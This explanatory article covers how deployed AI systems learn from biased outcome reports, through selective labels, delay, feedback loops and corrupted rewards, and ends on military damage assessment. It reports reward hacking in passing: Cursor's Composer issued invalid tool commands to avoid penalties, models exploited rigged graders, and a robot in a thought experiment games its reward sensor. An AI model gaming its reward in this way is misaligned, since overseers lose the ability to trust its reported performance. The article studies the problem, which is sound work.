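# What deployed AI systems learn when outcome feedback is systematically wrong

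## How does a deployed system learn from reported outcomes?

Many AI systems keep changing after their developers release them. A bank refits its credit model once it knows which borrowers repaid, and the company behind a coding assistant adjusts it according to whether programmers keep the code it writes. These updates use outcome feedback, which is information about how decisions the system made or advised turned out. Such feedback lets a system improve on problems its developers did not foresee, but it also makes the system depend on the accuracy of reports from technicians, customers, sensors and other software. Collecting more reports usually helps if their errors are random, but if the errors run in a consistent direction, the system can learn them together with the task. An ordinary accuracy test may miss this because it compares predictions with the same faulty reports.

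### One decision, from prediction to update

Suppose a factory uses software that advises on worn conveyor drives. For each breakdown, it recommends either replacing the bearing or realigning the shaft. A technician enters the machine's age, load and vibration readings. The model uses these to predict how likely each repair is to last ninety days, and the software recommends the likelier one. The true outcome is whether the drive runs for ninety days after the repair or fails again. The reported outcome is what someone records, such as the code "fixed" that the technician enters when closing the work order. The database stores this code with the machine's readings, and it becomes a label, which is the answer attached to a past case in training data. At the end of the month, engineers update the model using the accumulated labels, and the new version advises on the next breakdown.

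The system updates only on the reported outcome. If the drive failed on day forty and another crew opened a new work order, the first order is still coded "fixed".

Real maintenance records can be incomplete or inaccurate. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a month of records from a rice processing plant in which one elevator had three separate orders (a bearing change, a sprocket change and "general maintenance"), but nothing linked them as one recurring fault. Root causes and actions taken were mostly missing. The *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) reports similar problems in wind turbine logs, where the recorded type of maintenance may differ from the work described in the text, and analysts need alarm logs and sensor data to confirm that a failure happened.

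Both papers provide evidence about reports, but neither shows a repair recommender that went wrong by learning from such records. Blaming outcome feedback for a bad system would also require showing that somebody updated the system from the faulty reports and that the update made it worse.

The cycle becomes a feedback loop when the system's decisions affect the data that engineers later use to update it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) borrows the distinction between open and closed loops from control engineering. The loop is open if every case enters the training data whatever the system decided, and the decision has no effect on the case. In the factory the loop is closed, because the software's advice determines which repair the technician tries and therefore which repair the database records.

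### What an update changes

Retraining is the most thorough kind of update because it changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn inputs into a prediction, and so can change how the model ranks cases. Recalibration is a lighter adjustment that leaves the ranking unchanged. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared the two on 1.35 million loans. For retraining, they refitted the model each year on the previous three years of outcomes. For recalibration, they adjusted the predicted probabilities of default by passing the old model's scores through a correction curve fitted to the latest year.

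*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, using reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor turns users' responses to the model into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the updated model's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often. Outcome feedback therefore works when the signal is close enough to what users want.

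A second way is to move the decision threshold, the score at which a prediction leads to an action. If managers hear that too many realignments fail, they can have the software recommend one only above 80% confidence instead of 60%, without changing the model. However, a threshold tuned this way is specific to one model. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), the threshold that kept false alarms to 2% differed more than threefold across six candidate models.

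AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can also learn through memory. They store notes after a task and retrieve them in later ones, which changes their behaviour while the weights stay fixed. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists memory alongside weights, prompts, tools and overall architecture as parts of an agent that feedback can alter. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, including its mistakes, and may then be stored as well. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same loop for rules that an agent infers from its experience. A faulty rule may shape later runs, from which the agent then derives the rule again, though the error need not grow.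 Correct notes can also become outdated. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested four ways of storing experience, from plain conversation history to reusable scripts, and in all four, outdated experience lost much of the benefit that valid experience brought.

Finally, staff can change the rules around the model. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine learning engineers and found that many patch a failing system before they consider retraining it. One had a model that kept misidentifying the Egyptian president because his name has so many spellings. Relabelling the training data would have taken far too long, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar strings. Such rules accumulate, and another engineer thought it too risky to remove old ones even after the models had improved. The same feedback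 can also be used for more than one of these routes. In the Telegram monitoring tool described in *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025), users' corrections can lead either to retraining a specialised model or to rewriting the instructions for a general one.

Where a system stores a wrong lesson affects how easily anyone can undo it. An engineer can read and delete a rule or a memory entry, though someone must first find the memory entry and all its copies. A wrong lesson in the weights has no single entry to delete, so the usual remedy is to correct the labels and retrain, which requires knowing which labels were wrong.

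### Proxies, random error and systematic error

The factory wants drives that stay in service, but it only has a closing code. The code is a proxy, a quantity recorded in place of the one that matters, and most outcome data consist of proxies. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the examples of medical costs standing in for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and supervisors' reviews for job performance. They argue that whoever picks a label assumes something about how it relates to the real target, usually without saying so. Testing the model on new records cannot check that assumption, because those records contain the proxy too.

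They recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still be worrying. With the repair software, the worry is that a perfect predictor of closing codes would be very good at spotting which technicians write "fixed" out of habit.

Errors in the codes may be random or systematic. If technicians occasionally pick the wrong line from a menu, equally often for both repairs and in both directions, the error is random. It makes the repairs harder to compare, but with enough jobs the better one will still have the higher recorded success rate. Systematic error favors one outcome or depends on the kind of case, so it does not average out with more data. For example, if the form comes pre-filled with "fixed", the records will be skewed toward that code, and collecting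 ten thousand of them instead of a hundred will not reduce the skew.

Even then the software might recommend the right repair, provided the reports are equally biased for both. Errors that depend on the action do more damage. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) models them by giving each treatment its own rates of false positives and false negatives. In the factory, a badly fitted bearing may seize within the hour, in front of the technician, while a badly aligned shaft drifts for weeks. Realignment would then have a higher false-success rate (the share of true failures that people report as successes) and would look better than it is.

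### Where systematic error comes from

An opponent may cause false outcome reports on purpose. An army that sets out inflatable tanks hopes that the other side will bomb them and record the tanks as destroyed. Research on strategic behaviour has mostly studied people who manipulate a system's inputs, such as a loan applicant who opens extra credit lines to look more creditworthy. Pagan and colleagues sorted 24 papers on feedback loops and found several in which people adapted their own characteristics or their measured features to the system, but none in which people strategically altered the outcome. This suggests that falsified outcomes have had less theoretical attention than falsified inputs, though the papers came from the literature on algorithmic fairness, so we can infer little from them about military or criminal deception.

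People can misreport outcomes without intending to harm the software. A technician whose bonus depends on first-time fixes has a reason to close the order as "fixed" and log the return visit as a new job. The technician may not know that the software learns from the codes.

Delay is harder to recognise as a source of error. Label delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its reported outcome. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) models it as a fixed lag, where the labels for today's data arrive some number of steps later while new, unlabelled data keep coming in. In that set-up, the model learns from old but correct information. Delay biases the reported outcomes when failures take time to surface and the database lists each repair as "fixed" until someone reports otherwise. Last week's repairs have had only a week in which to fail, so the newest records always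 look best, as does any repair method the factory has just introduced.

The remaining source is the system itself, which can influence both which outcomes people see and which outcomes occur. The first effect produces selective labels, which are outcomes known only for cases that received a certain decision. In the examples from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), a lender must make a loan to learn whether the applicant repays, and an employer must hire a candidate to learn how they perform. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that evaluation suffers as much as training, because the test data come from the same decision process that people hope to improve. Once the repair software stops recommending realignment, it gets no more evidence about realignment, so an early mistake can become permanent.

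A system can even exploit such gaps during training. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. They fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Some become more likely to come true as a result, and others less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both. A bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that sends everyone down the fastest road fills that road with traffic.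 One system can also change the outcomes from which another learns. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) describes a web page on which one program selects products and another selects reviews, so a change to either alters the clicks from which the other learns.

### Wrong reports and misleading true ones

All four sources can teach a system the wrong lesson, but only some involve a wrong report. For example, three entries in the factory's database could all have the code "fixed" after a realignment.

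In one case, a drive failed on day forty and nobody amended the entry, so the report is false. Guerdan and colleagues call such errors outcome measurement error when they are systematic.

In another case, the drive did last, as did nearly all the others that technicians realigned, but they had tried realignment only on lightly loaded machines. Each report is true, but the cases are unrepresentative, so a model trained on them may overrate realignment for heavily loaded ones. Selective labels cause this error when the people or software making the earlier decisions chose cases by some relevant feature, as they nearly always do.

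The third drive lasted because the software had flagged it as likely to fail and the foreman had it greased every week. The report is again true, but this time the system changed the outcome. If engineers retrain on such entries without recording the greasing, the model will rate similar drives as safe, and the foreman may stop greasing them. The same can happen at a school that predicts which pupils will drop out and then helps them. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and colleagues showing that models built on such data underestimate the risk for high-risk people who would respond best to help.

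These problems need different remedies. An inspector who went back to all three machines would catch the unamended entry and confirm the other two. The factory has no outcomes from realignments on heavy machines, and it needs them to correct for the unrepresentative cases. For the greased drive, it needs to know what would have happened without the grease, and inspecting the drive cannot show this. Real cases often combine these problems. For example, courts observe re-arrest only among the defendants they release, and re-arrest is a doubtful measure of reoffending.

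The system's own influence is not always harmful, and it may be less of a threat than the word "loop" suggests. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender started out underestimating one group's interest in a video, and the loop removed the bias over time because each new click was an accurate reading. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved a more general result. Suppose that some part of the outcome, however small, does not depend on the model, such as the real quality of a video. Then repeated retraining, with a suitable penalty on large predictions, converges to the direction of that stable part even if the model's own influence is far stronger. (If the influence differs from case to case, retraining can still settle, but on a distorted version of the signal.)

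This is reassuring about outcomes that the system has changed, but it gives no protection against false reports, because the proof concerns recorded outcomes, whether or not the records are true. If a technician writes "fixed" after every realignment, whatever the software predicted, the resulting error in the data does not depend on the model. Retraining will then converge to a model that reflects both the true outcomes and the technician's habit.

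## What does a system learn when the reports err in one direction?

A habit like the technician's can make realignment look more effective than it is. The size of this effect, and whether the software ends up recommending the wrong repair, depend on two error rates for each repair.

### The reported success rate

Take one option, such as realignment, and call its true success rate p. Let f be its false-success rate, and let m be the share of true successes that people report as failures. Reported successes then come from two places. A share p of all cases succeed, and people report a share 1 − m of those correctly. The remaining share 1 − p fail, and people report a share f of those as successes. Adding the two gives the reported success rate r:

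r = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − m)p

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives a general version of the formula in which f and m can differ from case to case. When f and m are constant, the graph of the formula against p is a straight line from f, for an option that never works, to 1 − m, for one that always works. The slope, 1 − f − m, is the fraction of a true difference between options that appears in the reports. If f and m add up to 1, the slope is zero and every option has the same reported rate, however good it is. If they add up to more than 1, better options have lower reported rates.

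Now suppose that two options have the same f and the same m, and that f and m add up to less than 1. The reported gap between the options is the true gap multiplied by the slope, so it shrinks, but the better option still comes out ahead. With f at 30% and m at 20%, a true advantage of ten percentage points appears as five. Detecting a gap half as wide with the same confidence takes roughly four times as many cases.

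The estimated rates are wrong even when their ranking is right, and this matters if the software acts only above some threshold. If 10% of outcomes flip in each direction, a repair that lasts 80% of the time is reported to last 74% of the time. Software that acts only when the reported rate is at least 80% therefore requires a true rate of at least 87.5%. Menon and colleagues proved that when flips are equally common in both directions, 50% is the only threshold that is the same for reported and true rates.

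The same slope turns up in the reinforcement learning of language models. In a common form of this training, the model writes several answers to one question, a program marks each as right or wrong, and the update makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the marks contain random errors. If b is the share of wrong answers and σ the standard deviation of the marks, then b changes at a rate proportional to

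−(1 − f − m) · b²(1 − b)² / σ

All the factors except the slope are positive, so the sign of the slope determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. They disappear over time if the slope is positive, drift in frequency if it is zero, and become dominant if it is negative. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python using marks they had deliberately corrupted. Its accuracy on new problems rose when the slope was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, errors that leave the slope positive slow learning but don't change the final result.

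Other experiments only partly support the formula. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty marking. In one, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the marks for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when the marks were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula gives a slope of 0.4 in that case and predicts only slower progress. False successes also did more damage than false failures at the same slope. The formula is therefore exact for reported averages but somewhat underestimates the harm of training a large model on them.

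### When the errors depend on the option

The ranking may no longer be correct once the options have different error rates. In the following example, nobody reports a success as a failure, so m is zero.

| Per 100 cases | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 60 | 50 |
| True failures | 40 | 50 |
| False-success rate | 10% | 60% |
| Failures reported as successes | 4 | 30 |
| Reported successes | 64 | 80 |

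A is ten points better than B, but the reports make it look sixteen points worse. Neither option's error rates add up to 1, so the reports still carry information within each option, but they can't be compared across options. The reversal begins once B's false-success rate passes 28%, well below the 60% assumed here.

More data strengthens the false conclusion that B is better. With ten reports on each option, A would still come out ahead by luck about one time in seven. With a hundred, that happens less than one time in a hundred, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval puts B's advantage between about 4 and 28 points. With ten thousand, the interval narrows to between 15 and 17 points, although B's true success rate is ten points lower than A's. A manager who switches every case from A to B sees the reported success rate rise from 64% to 80% while ten more cases in every hundred fail.

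Errors can also change how a model ranks cases under a single option. Suppose one drive has a 90% chance of lasting, but its plant records the wrong outcome for 40% of drives that last and 40% of drives that fail. Another drive has a 70% chance of lasting and is in a plant with perfect records. The reported rates are 58% and 70%, so a model would rank the better drive lower. Menon and colleagues found conditions that preserve the correct order, the main one being that errors are most common for borderline cases and become rarer as cases become clearer. In one test, they flipped nearly 30% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens in this pattern, and a suitable algorithm still classified 95.7% of new digits correctly.

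That is reassuring when the errors are honest mistakes, since people tend to err on hard cases. It is much less reassuring when the people reporting are deceptive or have a bonus at stake, because they may most want to hide the obvious failures.

### Why a test on held-out reports misses the error

A test on held-out cases, which developers keep out of training, relies on the same kind of reports, so it favours a model that predicts 64% for A and 80% for B. Suppose a rival model predicted the true rates, 60% for A and 50% for B. On option B, its average squared error against the held-out reports would be 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the model that had learned from the false reports. A team that chose between them on this test would reject the model with the true rates.

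*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) simulates this effect with 100,000 cases in which one group's recorded outcomes are worse than its true ones, as might happen if bank clerks enforced repayment deadlines more strictly for women. Baumann trained a model on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. For the affected group, the model's predicted probabilities matched the recorded outcomes at every level of bias, but they matched the true outcomes less closely as the bias grew. Baumann could measure this mismatch only because the simulation kept both the true and the recorded outcomes.

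If a disease appears less often in one group's medical records, the group may be healthier or its doctors may be missing the diagnosis. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) calls the label bias from missed diagnoses "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". Telling the two explanations apart requires outside information, such as a second measure of health or a dedicated study.

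### When the learner can find the error

Options A and B were fixed in advance, but a language model in training generates its own options and may produce one that the marking program scores wrongly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the marking program was rigged to accept wrong answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model ended up solving only 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% when the marking was accurate. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a feature that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

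A low average error rate can therefore be misleading. If one wrong answer in a hundred contains the magic word, the overall false-success rate is about 1% and the slope is close to 1, which looks harmless. But the false-success rate among answers with the word is 100%. Training makes these answers, the model's equivalent of option B, more common, so the overall rate rises.

Random errors contain no consistent pattern for a system to learn, which is why Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. A checker's error rate can also change because the model gets better at producing plausible answers. In one study they review, a checker that worked without reference solutions passed 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one. An error rate measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end, although Gupta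 and Joshi note that nobody has yet tracked this directly during reinforcement learning.

### Failures that arrive late

Delayed reports can cause the same reversal even when every report is true. Suppose options A and B both fail 10% of the time, and the database counts each case as a success until someone reports a failure. After 30 days, users have reported 80% of A's failures but only 20% of B's. The recorded failure rates are then 8% for A and 2% for B, so B appears to fail a quarter as often.

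In the formula, the delay gives A a false-success rate of 20% and B one of 80%. B's true failure rate could be 39%, and B would still look slightly better than A on day 30. An option that fails slowly has an advantage over one that fails at once, and the advantage is largest when the team retrains quickly.

This error shrinks as the missing failures come in, and eventually both options show 10%. Whether the model benefits depends on how the training pipeline handles labels. If the pipeline copies each label on day 30 and never updates it, the error is permanent. If it updates old labels but trains only on the last two months of cases, the error persists because new, incomplete cases keep replacing the mature ones. Waiting until nearly all failures are known removes the bias but means training the model on older data. The same trade-off arises in card payments, where a customer may notice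 a fraud only weeks later.

### Outcomes recorded only where the system looks

Selective labels differ from the problems discussed so far because many cases have no report at all, right or wrong. Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in 2017 and stressed that it is hard because whoever made the earlier decisions may have relied on information that nobody recorded.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants whose files look identical. Its loan officers learn in interviews which half have steady work. In that half, 90% would repay a loan, compared with 50% in the other half. The officers lend only to the first half, so the data contain 500 loans with a 90% repayment rate, and a model trained on them predicts a 90% chance of repayment for anyone with such a file. If the bank then drops the interviews and lends to everyone the model approves, only 70% repay. Testing the model on held-out loans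 would not have revealed the error, because those borrowers had also passed the interview. D'Amour describes recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on evaluating systems in this situation, which they tried on a criminal justice case.

Overconfidence of this sort tends to correct itself because the bad loans soon show up in the data, but excessive pessimism does not, since rejected applicants produce no repayment data. A recommender simulation reprinted in Baumann's dissertation, and first published with Pagan and colleagues, has the same structure. The recommender began with no information and learned only from users to whom it had shown a video. It soon made accurate predictions for the group with the higher average interest. It took far longer to do so for the other group, and learned about them only because random noise occasionally led it to show them the video.

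A small bias in where the system looks can also reinforce itself. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) isolated the mechanism with an urn model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. A town has two areas and one police officer. The urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for the other, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer visits, and the ball goes back in the urn. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, and finding one adds another ball of that area's colour. Every recorded crime is real, but crimes in the area the officer didn't visit go unrecorded.

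If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is random, with a probability distribution that depends only on the starting balls. Starting with one ball of each colour makes every split equally likely, so two identical areas may end up with 90% and 10% of the patrols. Later data would not push the split back towards half and half, because the officer finds nine times as many crimes in the area visited nine times as often.

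If the two areas' crime rates differ at all, the share of visits going to the higher-crime area tends towards 100%, because that area adds slightly more balls to the urn per visit and each extra ball makes another visit more likely. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, a fair division would send the officer to the second area only 52% of the time.

That result describes the very long run, and with rates this close, the urn would take extremely long to get there. The number of balls for the busier area grows roughly as the 1.1th power of the number for the other, so an urn that starts with many balls, split evenly, would have to grow more than a billionfold to reach nine to one. Over any realistic period, chance would mostly determine the split between two such areas, as it does when the rates are equal.

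The process speeds up if the rates are further apart or the system forgets old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated both, using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug crime in Oakland. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, at an estimated 3.69 a day, with the area with the second most, at 2.82. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, though a split proportional to the estimated rates would have sent 56.7% there.

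Crimes reported by residents help because these reports arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Giving them equal weight reduced the error in the simulation but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues could remove it by discarding more of the officer's own discoveries in areas with more patrols. It is doubtful that recorded crime follows true crime, and they acknowledge that the remedy may fail if it doesn't. The study shows how such a loop can arise from accurate records, but it does not measure what happened in any police force.

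### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect what people record but not how much crime there is. When predictions change the outcomes themselves, each new version of the model changes the outcomes that the next version has to predict. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two possible end points of this retraining. A model is stable if retraining on the outcomes it brings about gives the same model back. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower prediction error, with each model judged on the outcomes it would itself bring about.

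Their example is a biased coin, which translates easily into lending. Suppose that at a neutral interest rate, 70% of one kind of borrower would repay and 30% of another. The bank offers better terms to borrowers it trusts, and the terms raise or lower the repayment rate by a fifth of the distance between the bank's prediction and 50%. The first model predicts 70% for the better group, but 74% repay because of the good terms. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% repay. The predictions soon settle at 75%, where they match the repayment rate and retraining no longer changes them.

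Yet the bank could have had a lower prediction error. If it had predicted 83.3%, the even better terms would have raised repayment to 76.7%. The prediction would have been too high, but the average squared error would have fallen from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the outcomes would have been less uncertain. Retraining can't lead the bank to this prediction, since even a bank that started at 83.3% would see 76.7% repayment in its data and keep lowering its prediction until it settled at 75%.

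"Optimal" here refers only to predictive accuracy. The other group's figures are the mirror image, so the optimal model predicts that 16.7% of them will repay. The bank charges them accordingly, which pushes their repayment rate down to 23.3%. That rate is 25% at the stable point and would have been 30% at a neutral interest rate. A bank that cared about its borrowers would not want either model, because both reduce this group's repayment rate.

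Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the measure of error is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the outcomes. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together, as in the lending example.

Another simulation in Baumann's dissertation shows how far a stable model can be from what its designers wanted to know. It has 1,000 users in two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, average interest in a video is 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. A recommender uses past clicks to predict the probability that each user will click, and recommends the video if that probability is above one half. Recommending the video raises the probability of a click by 20%, and not recommending it lowers the probability by 20%.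 After every round, the system retrains on the new clicks.

The model starts out unbiased. After about 10,000 steps, it settles into overestimating the first group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimating the second's by about 0.2, which roughly doubles the apparent gap between them. The model predicts clicks accurately, and all the clicks were real. Its error is visible only when its estimates are compared with the users' underlying interest, which the simulation stores but a real platform would not have. The result shows that such a loop can distort what a system learns, but it is weak evidence of how large the distortion is on actual platforms, because the designers chose the 20% effect.

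### What a learner can recover from corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in general, even a clever learner can't detect that its feedback is wrong and correct for it. In the paper's model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward and an observed reward, which differ in corrupt states. One example is a household robot that learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

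The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and a reward of 0.3 becomes 0.7, while the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same readings. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. If every kind of corruption is possible, any strategy's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knew the true rewards, is at least half that of the worst strategy. The robot may suspect that the shower reading is false, but it can't rule out that the shower reading is right and the reward for baking cakes is false.

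Options A and B are a small example of this. Reported rates of 64% and 80% fit the world in the table, where A is better, and a world with no errors, where B is better, equally well. Someone who knew f and m could solve the formula for p, but the reports don't include f and m.

A system therefore has to assume something about the errors, and not every plausible assumption is enough. Everitt and colleagues studied worlds with only a few corrupt states, where the agent can go anywhere, stay as long as it likes and find plenty of states with high true rewards. An agent could still do almost as badly as possible in these worlds, whether it maximised observed reward or treated the observed rewards as evidence and tried to infer the true ones. Because the agent learns about a state only while it is in that state, it gets no evidence from other states that an observed reward is inflated.

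If the agent can learn about each state from other states, it can recover the true rewards when it can observe every state from at least one place where readings are known to be accurate. It can also do so when at most q places give corrupt readings and it can observe every state from more than 2q places, because a majority is then always right. In the factory, people other than the technician who did the repair would also report on it. If at most one reporter were unreliable, three reporters would be enough to guarantee a correct majority.

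The reporters' errors must also be independent, or at least not all happen together. Three departments that copy the same work order count as one reporter. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of nine leading language models used as judges, whose errors were so similar that they were worth about two independent votes. With nine independent observers, five can outvote four who are wrong, but with two, one wrong observer ties the vote.

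Where no second source exists, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less hard. A "quantilising" agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, rather than picking the state with the highest. This makes it unlikely to land on a corrupt state if corrupt states are rare and good ones are common. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the other favourable conditions hold, its average loss is no more than about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

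The method depends on having many good options to choose from. With only A and B, choosing at random would give a true success rate of 55%, compared with 50% from trusting the reports and 60% from always choosing A.

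## How far have reported results of military strikes been from the truth?

An air force can seldom send someone to inspect a target it has bombed. It has to infer the result from what pilots saw, what cameras recorded and what the enemy does next, and the enemy often wants to mislead it. In a few wars, better evidence arrived later, so we can measure how wrong the first reports were. Whether software such as the Pentagon's Project Maven learns from such reports is a separate question.

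### From a hit to a lost capability

Battle damage assessment is the military process of estimating what a strike did to its target. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win*, an analysis written after the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, breaks it into three questions: what physical damage the strike did, whether the target can still do its job, and how the loss affects the enemy's wider force.

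Suppose a bomb lands on the entrance of an underground missile base with a mobile launcher parked inside. Analysts first see from satellite images and aircraft video that the entrance has collapsed. They then judge whether the base still works. For now it doesn't, because the launcher can't get out. Finally, they estimate how many missiles the enemy can still fire in a day, which depends on how many other launchers it has and how soon a crew with a bulldozer can reopen the tunnel. Each step takes more guesswork than the one before. Analysts may be able to confirm the physical damage from an image within hours, but Just Security notes that finding out whether an underground facility survived often takes weeks.

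The strike in this example hit the base and buried the launcher without destroying it, so the launcher will be usable again once someone digs it out. "Repaired" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that engineers rebuilt a wrecked launcher or only cleared the road to a working one.

Official statements often do not separate destroyed targets from damaged or buried ones. *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (Cooper, 2026), the written testimony of the admiral who commands American forces in the Middle East, states that those forces "destroyed or buried" much of Iran's stock of missiles and launchers. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* points out that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, also did not distinguish between destroyed, damaged and buried missile sites when he summed up the campaign in April 2026. Caine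 said in the same briefing that the military had achieved its aim of destroying Iran's arms industry and that it had "attacked" 90% of the weapons factories.

The confusion can also exaggerate a recovery. The Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Iran had "restored operational access" to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran's Missiles Aren't Gone* (2026) says instead that Iran had "rebuilt" the 30 sites.

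### British night bombing, 1941

In 1941, British crews who bombed Germany at night reported on their return whether they had attacked the target. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant who worked for Churchill's scientific adviser, compared these reports with more than 600 photographs that the bombers' cameras had taken on raids in June and July. The Butt Report of August 1941 concluded that, of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it.

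About a third of the aircraft sent out did not claim to have attacked the target. So for every 90 that took off, roughly 60 crews reported an attack, and roughly 20 of those got within five miles of the target. If none of the other 30 aircraft got that close, 70 failed and 40 of those reported success, a false-success rate of 57%. Five miles is a generous standard, and Butt tested only whether the bombers had arrived, not what their bombs had damaged.

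The error also varied with the target and the moonlight. Two in three recorded attacks on French ports came within five miles of the target, but only one in ten of those on the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, did. The proportion was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. Of thirty recorded attacks, about twenty would therefore have come that close at the French ports, but only three in the Ruhr. A planner who compared targets by the crews' reports would have made the same mistake as the manager who preferred option B to option A.

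Senior air force officers disputed the statistics. Not every aircraft carried a camera, and the figures could be off if the crews with cameras differed from the rest. But chance alone would move a proportion based on 600 photographs by only about four percentage points either way. The crews were navigating in the dark over a blacked-out country, so they could have been wrong without lying, and most of them probably believed they had found the target.

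### Serbian armour in Kosovo, 1999

NATO's pilots in Kosovo had much better equipment, but they faced an army that was trying to make their count of its losses inaccurate. When the bombing ended in June 1999, the Pentagon put Serbian losses at about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 artillery pieces and mortars. Cockpit video seemed to support the tank figure. Months later, according to Just Security, NATO could confirm hits on only 93 tanks, of which 26 were completely destroyed.

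NATO's investigators reached the figure of 93 by counting the strikes on tanks that they judged successful, based on site visits, cockpit video, satellite images and interviews with pilots. In May 2000, John Barry and Evan Thomas reported in Newsweek, in *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, that an unreleased air force study had verified the destruction of just 14 tanks, 18 personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces. They also reported that investigators on the ground had found evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had listed as confirmed. The Pentagon stood by the figure of 93. Its officers replied that wreckage was only one kind of evidence and that the Serbs had had time to remove some of it.

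The original tank claim was too high by about 30% if the true number is 93, and by a factor of more than eight if it is 14. The truth probably lies in between. A missing wreck doesn't prove that a pilot missed, so the ground counts are minimums. But NATO based its figure of 93 partly on the same kind of video that had produced the original claims, so that figure was not a fully independent check.

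Decoys account for some of the gap. Serbian troops made fake artillery pieces out of logs and old truck wheels, and they protected one bridge by building a fake one from plastic sheeting a few hundred yards away. NATO pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, and from that height the decoys could pass for real. A pilot who destroys a decoy reports a success in good faith, because the bomb hit the object he aimed at, the video shows the explosion, and the next day's satellite image shows something burnt. More pictures of the same kind make the false report look better supported. More accurate bombing doesn't help either, because accurate pilots also hit more decoys.

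Just Security calls NATO's early numbers "premature" rather than fraudulent. That is fair to the pilots, but waiting would not have revealed that a target was just a burnt log unless someone inspected it up close.

### Iranian launchers and missiles, 2025 and 2026

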